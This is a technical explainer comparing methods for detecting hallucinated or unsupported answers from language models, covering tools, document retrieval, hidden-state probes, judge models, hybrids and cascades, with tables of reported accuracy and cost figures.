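Which detector to use depends mostly on what the user can check an answer against. An exact tool is the best first choice because its result doesn't depend on what any model has learned. If there isn't one, the next choices are, in order, a trusted source, the generator's internal signals and a judgement from the text alone. The table shows which detector to try first in each situation and how to tell from a set of labelled answers that it is failing.

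| What is available | First detector to try | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| An exact tool | The tool, with tests written by the person who set the task | It rejects right answers, or passes wrong ones that its tests don't cover |
| A trusted source on the subject | A search for each claim, then a comparison | Many claims come back without evidence, or the passages found don't mention the claim |
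| The model's weights and labelled answers | A probe | It does no better than answer length or token probabilities, or gets much worse on a new type of question |
| Token probabilities | The lowest probability in the exact answer, or the logit margin for a yes-or-no question | It flags right answers that are long or freely worded |
| Text only | A judge from another model family | It approves nearly everything with high confidence |

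Su and colleagues give examples of two of these failures. In the first, the checker misjudged two answers because the search found no relevant passage. It rejected a correct answer naming Taylor Momsen as the actress who played Cindy Lou Who in a 2000 film, and it accepted an answer naming the wrong composers for the theme of the television series *S.W.A.T.* When given a relevant passage, it judged both correctly. In the second, a model answered that Foo Fighters formed before Awolnation and added some history. A detector using uncertainty scores wrongly counted the many possible wordings as doubt about the fact.

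Judges that see only text can fail without any drop in confidence. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. On 200 general responses without a reference for comparison, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96.

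JEV did much better when it could judge an answer directly from the text. It came within about two points of GPT-6 Astra at checking answers against supplied evidence, but trailed it by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. A fast judge is therefore a reasonable first choice for comparing an answer with a passage, but a poor one for checking a calculation.

The acceptable delay and error rate determine whether one detector is enough. If a warning must appear almost as soon as the answer ends, the options are a probe, token probabilities or a fast judge. If a missed error would have serious consequences, the user should check every answer against the tool or source. Between these extremes, a combination of detectors may catch nearly as many errors with less time and expense.

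### Internal signals and documents on the same answers

Su and colleagues compared detectors directly using UniFact, a framework they published in December 2025. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B answer 500 questions from each of six sets and ran every detector on the same answers. Thirteen detectors used signals from the generator, including its probabilities, hidden states and repeated answers. Four searched Wikipedia, and five were hybrids. The table gives the AUROC of the best detector of each type.

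| Questions | Llama: generator | Llama: documents | Llama: hybrid | Qwen: generator | Qwen: documents | Qwen: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| NQ-Open | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| PopQA | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA, comparisons | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, comparisons | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
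| 2WikiMultihopQA, linked facts | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

Detectors based on generator signals beat those based on documents in seven of the twelve comparisons and lost in five. A hybrid was best in ten, though some of the leads are too small to mean much with 500 questions. The table also compares the best detector from each group, chosen after the results were known, which favours groups with more detectors. Users have to choose beforehand, so a better guide is each detector's average over all twelve columns. The best hybrid averages 0.76, and no detector used alone averages more than 0.69.

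Su and colleagues built their hybrids in two ways. One is a plain average:

hybrid score = 0.5 × generator score + 0.5 × document score

The other, which had the average of 0.76, is a pipeline in which a language model classifies the retrieved passages as supporting the answer, contradicting it or not containing enough information. The pipeline accepts either of the first two verdicts. If the information is insufficient, it instead uses the entropy of the generator's predictions, adjusted for length.

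Letting the checker abstain seems to matter a great deal. For Llama's answers to PopQA, the document check alone had an AUROC of 0.49, the entropy score 0.59, and the average of the two 0.54. The pipeline reached 0.81. It probably did so much better because the standalone checker had to give a verdict even when the search had failed. But a pipeline can't help when neither of its parts can detect the errors. For Qwen's answers to the linked-fact questions, the document check and the entropy score were both close to guessing, as was the pipeline, at 0.50. A probe on hidden states reached 0.72 on those answers.

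The researchers also measured how far the detectors' mistakes overlapped. When one detector misjudged an answer, another of the same type was right about half the time, while one of the other type was right 63% of the time. These averages include both missed errors and false alarms. If the mistakes were independent, the second detector would be as accurate on these answers as on any others, which would average roughly two thirds based on the other reported figures. Mistakes were therefore nearly independent between the two types but overlapped substantially within each type.

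### Hybrids that join the signals earlier

UniFact's hybrids combine finished scores or verdicts, but a detector can also learn how to weigh and combine the underlying signals. In *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency*, Song, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a question directly, answer it again with written reasoning, and then guess the question from its direct answer. They trained a small network on the hidden states from all three. The network splits the reasoning into steps and can give it less weight when the other signals suggest that it is unreliable.

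The results for Qwen2.5-7B show why combining hidden states with written reasoning might help. HaloScope, which reads hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.79 on common misconceptions and 0.70 on grade-school mathematics. V-STaR, which checks written reasoning, had 0.64 and 0.77. The hybrid reached 0.84 and 0.79. Not every hidden-state detector does better on misconceptions than on mathematics, since SAPLMA scored only 0.60 on both tasks here, far below its results in OpenHalDet. The hybrid needs labelled answers, and the model must write two extra pieces of text, so it takes much more compute to run than an ordinary probe.

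When an answer is based on retrieved passages, a detector can compare the passages directly with the hidden states. *LatentAudit* does this without a judge or another model answer. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, average the hidden states of the answer's most important tokens into a vector a. A small embedding model turns the passages into another vector, and a linear map fitted on 200 labelled examples converts it to a vector d of the same size as a. The score is the distance

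D = √((a − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − d))

where Σ describes how the differences vary across the 200 examples. An unusual difference therefore counts for more than one that is common in every answer. On medical questions answered by Llama-3-8B, the AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.948 for a GPT-4o judge. The score took 0.77 milliseconds to compute, while the judge took about 5.3 seconds.

The researchers created the unfaithful cases by replacing the passages with contradictory ones, which probably made these cases easier to detect than a model's ordinary mistakes. In a harder test on questions that require several facts, the AUROC was 0.993 when the passages contradicted the answer, but 0.855 when they were on topic and only partly supported it.

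### Using a probe to reduce the number of searches

A simpler combination runs a cheap detector on every answer and an expensive one only on the answers it flags. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A probe flags 90 of the wrong answers and 270 of the right ones, and sends these 360 to a document check. The check flags 80% of the wrong answers it receives and 5% of the right ones:

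errors caught = 90 × 0.80 = 72

false alarms = 270 × 0.05 = 13.5, or about 14

Checking all 1,000 answers against documents would catch 80 errors and cause 45 false alarms. The two-stage system misses eight more errors, but it needs 64% fewer document checks and causes about 31 fewer false alarms. About 84% of its flags are correct, compared with 64% when checking every answer against documents.

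The calculation assumes that the detectors' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that their misses overlap, so that the 10 errors the probe misses are among the 20 that the document check would miss. The probe then sends on 90 errors, of which the check misses 10, and the system catches 80. Shared misses therefore do no harm in this arrangement, because the probe filters out only errors that the document check would have missed.

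They matter more to a user who runs both detectors to catch more errors and flags an answer if either detector flags it. The document check then needs to run only on the 640 answers the probe didn't flag. The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Document checks | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 90 | 270 |
| Document check alone | 1,000 | 80 | 45 |
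| Both must flag, independent mistakes | 360 | 72 | 14 |
| Both must flag, shared misses | 360 | 80 | 14 |
| Either may flag, independent mistakes | 640 | 98 | 302 |
| Either may flag, shared misses | 640 | 90 | 302 |

If both detectors miss the same errors, the 640 extra checks catch nothing new and add about 32 false alarms to the probe's 270. The detectors can also share false alarms. If all 45 right answers that the document check would flag were among the 270 sent on by the probe, the two-stage system would cause 45 false alarms, as many as the document check alone. It would still save searches, but would no longer save the reviewer any work.

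A user can measure the overlap by running both detectors on the same labelled answers and counting the errors that both miss. In this example, independent detectors would both miss about two of 100 errors. If the user's detectors both miss ten, replacing the second detector with a different one may help more than improving either of them.

### Training a probe on the results of outside checks

A user can also run the expensive check only during preparation, train a probe on its results, and then use the probe alone. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, from April 2026, tried this with Llama-2-7B's answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that couldn't be answered from the passages.

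The researchers labelled the answers automatically in two ways. The first method accepted a response if it contained a reference answer or, failing that, if its similarity in meaning to a reference answer was above 0.72. For unanswerable questions, it accepted only responses that declined to answer. The second method used Mistral-7B to judge, from the passage, question and response, whether the passage fully supported the response. The researchers trained the main probes only on Mistral's judgments.

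On 5,000 separate answers, a small network that averaged all the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.744. The best of four larger designs, a transformer that first compared tokens within each layer and then compared the layers, had an AUROC of 0.858.

These scores may largely measure agreement with the automatic labels, because no person labelled the test answers. Anyone using this method should therefore label a test set by hand. The experiment also covers only one model and one dataset. The finished probe cannot look anything up, so it is less suited to catching facts the generator has learned wrongly than to checking answers based on passages in the prompt, where the hidden states reflect the evidence.

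### Reading the hidden states of a self-check

When a model checks a statement, its hidden states can contain more information than its verdict. Srey, Wu and Luu (September 2025) use these states without labelled answers in IRIS, a method described in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*. They prompt a model to examine a statement step by step and give the probability that it is true. They then train a small network to predict that probability from the hidden state at the last token of the check, and use the network's output as the final score.

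Tests of the method used Llama-3.1-8B on three collections: short factual statements (True-False), ChatGPT's answers on several subjects (HaluEval2) and continuations of Wikipedia articles by six models (HELM). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary prompt | 87.5 | 63.7 | 62.1 |
| IRIS | 90.4 | 70.6 | 68.4 |
| Probe on the statement, trained on correct labels | 89.7 | 73.3 | 73.6 |
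| Probe on the check, trained on correct labels | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the detector reads the check or the statement, and reading the check adds 2 to 4 points. IRIS improves on the model's own verdicts even though its training labels come from the same model. This is probably because some errors in the stated probabilities are random, and a network trained on many examples averages them out. The gain was larger in smaller models. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, IRIS beat the stated confidence by 12% on True-False.

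However, averaging can't remove a false belief. IRIS's 93.22% accuracy on HaluEval2's open-domain questions is also less impressive than it looks, because both supervised probes had exactly the same accuracy. This suggests that all three may have given nearly every statement the same label on a small, unbalanced test.

The network needs some retraining, or at least retesting, when the subject changes. Across six topics, training on one and testing on another lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, and by as much as 10 for some pairs. A user who has no statements to train on can have the model write some. Training on 32 model-written statements gave 86.3% accuracy on True-False, slightly below the best ordinary prompt.

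### Sending doubtful cases to a slower judge

In a cascade, a fast judge decides the cases where its confidence is high and sends the rest to a slower judge, whose verdict replaces the first. Unlike the probe and document check above, a cascade can also send a correct answer to the slower judge without flagging it.

In the JEV study, Li and colleagues tested a cascade from JEV to GPT-6 Astra on picking the better answer in 1,610 pairs. JEV judged each pair in both orders. With a threshold set beforehand, the cascade sent 31% of the pairs to GPT-6. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

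The saving depends on how many pairs the fast judge can handle alone. In a later test on 570 pairs from two new sets of problems, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent 74% of the pairs on to GPT-6, so it saved only about a quarter of the fee.

The researchers chose those thresholds using 100 labelled pairs from each new set. When they picked the threshold that scored best on about 100 labels, the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy was 45%. They reduced that risk to about 5% by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy instead. All these tests required choosing between two answers, which can be easier than deciding whether a single answer is wrong.

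Shared errors limit how much accuracy a cascade can add:

gain over the slow judge = (F − S) / N

Here, among the cases the fast judge keeps, F is the number that only the fast judge would get right and S is the number that only the slow judge would get right. N is the total number of cases. Suppose the fast judge keeps 700 of 1,000 cases. Both judges would be right on 660 of these and wrong on 30, the fast judge alone would be right on seven, and the slow judge alone on three. The cascade gains (7 − 3)/1,000, or 0.4 points, and the 30 shared errors remain. JEV and GPT-6 came close to the extreme case, since they were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332 items where JEV's confidence was at its maximum.

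Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often judges made the same errors when scoring texts against written criteria, using nine sets of human judgements. They compared JEV's 84 most confident errors across seven of the sets with the verdicts of three low-priced language models. The language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Cascades from JEV to low-priced models gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen on the test items.

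Some of these shared errors may be due to doubtful labels. In the sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed about 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors. The two JEV studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found that a cascade can save money with little loss of accuracy, and neither found a large gain over a strong judge.

Fast judges can also check one another. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) tested five decision models on 9,852 items covering five types of error. Its cascade starts with the most accurate fast judge and sends that judge's least confident verdicts to a second judge and then a third. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of wrong items caught and the percentage of right items passed. GPT-6 Sol is a slower general-purpose model.

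| Type of error | Best fast judge | Cascade of three | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| Invented or unverifiable claims | 82.7 | 84.6 | 82.0 |
| Not supported by the supplied text | 82.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3 | 73.3 | 77.1 |
| Breaks an instruction | 71.1 | 71.8 | 78.9 |

On the first three types, the cascade cost 1% to 3% as much as GPT-6 Sol. The researchers used the test items to choose how many cases to send on, but choosing with separate items lowered the results by at most about half a point. On self-contradictions, the best setting sent no cases on. Perplexity's Decider, the best fast judge for that type, shared many mistakes with the others. Both judges in a pair were wrong on more than half of the items that either got wrong. For self-contradictions and broken instructions, a user would do better to send items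 straight to the slower model.

Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can suit different uses. When checking for claims that the supplied text didn't support, Decider missed 31% of the errors and wrongly flagged 3% of the correct responses, while GPT-6 Sol missed 6% and wrongly flagged 29%. Decider is therefore the better choice when review time is short.
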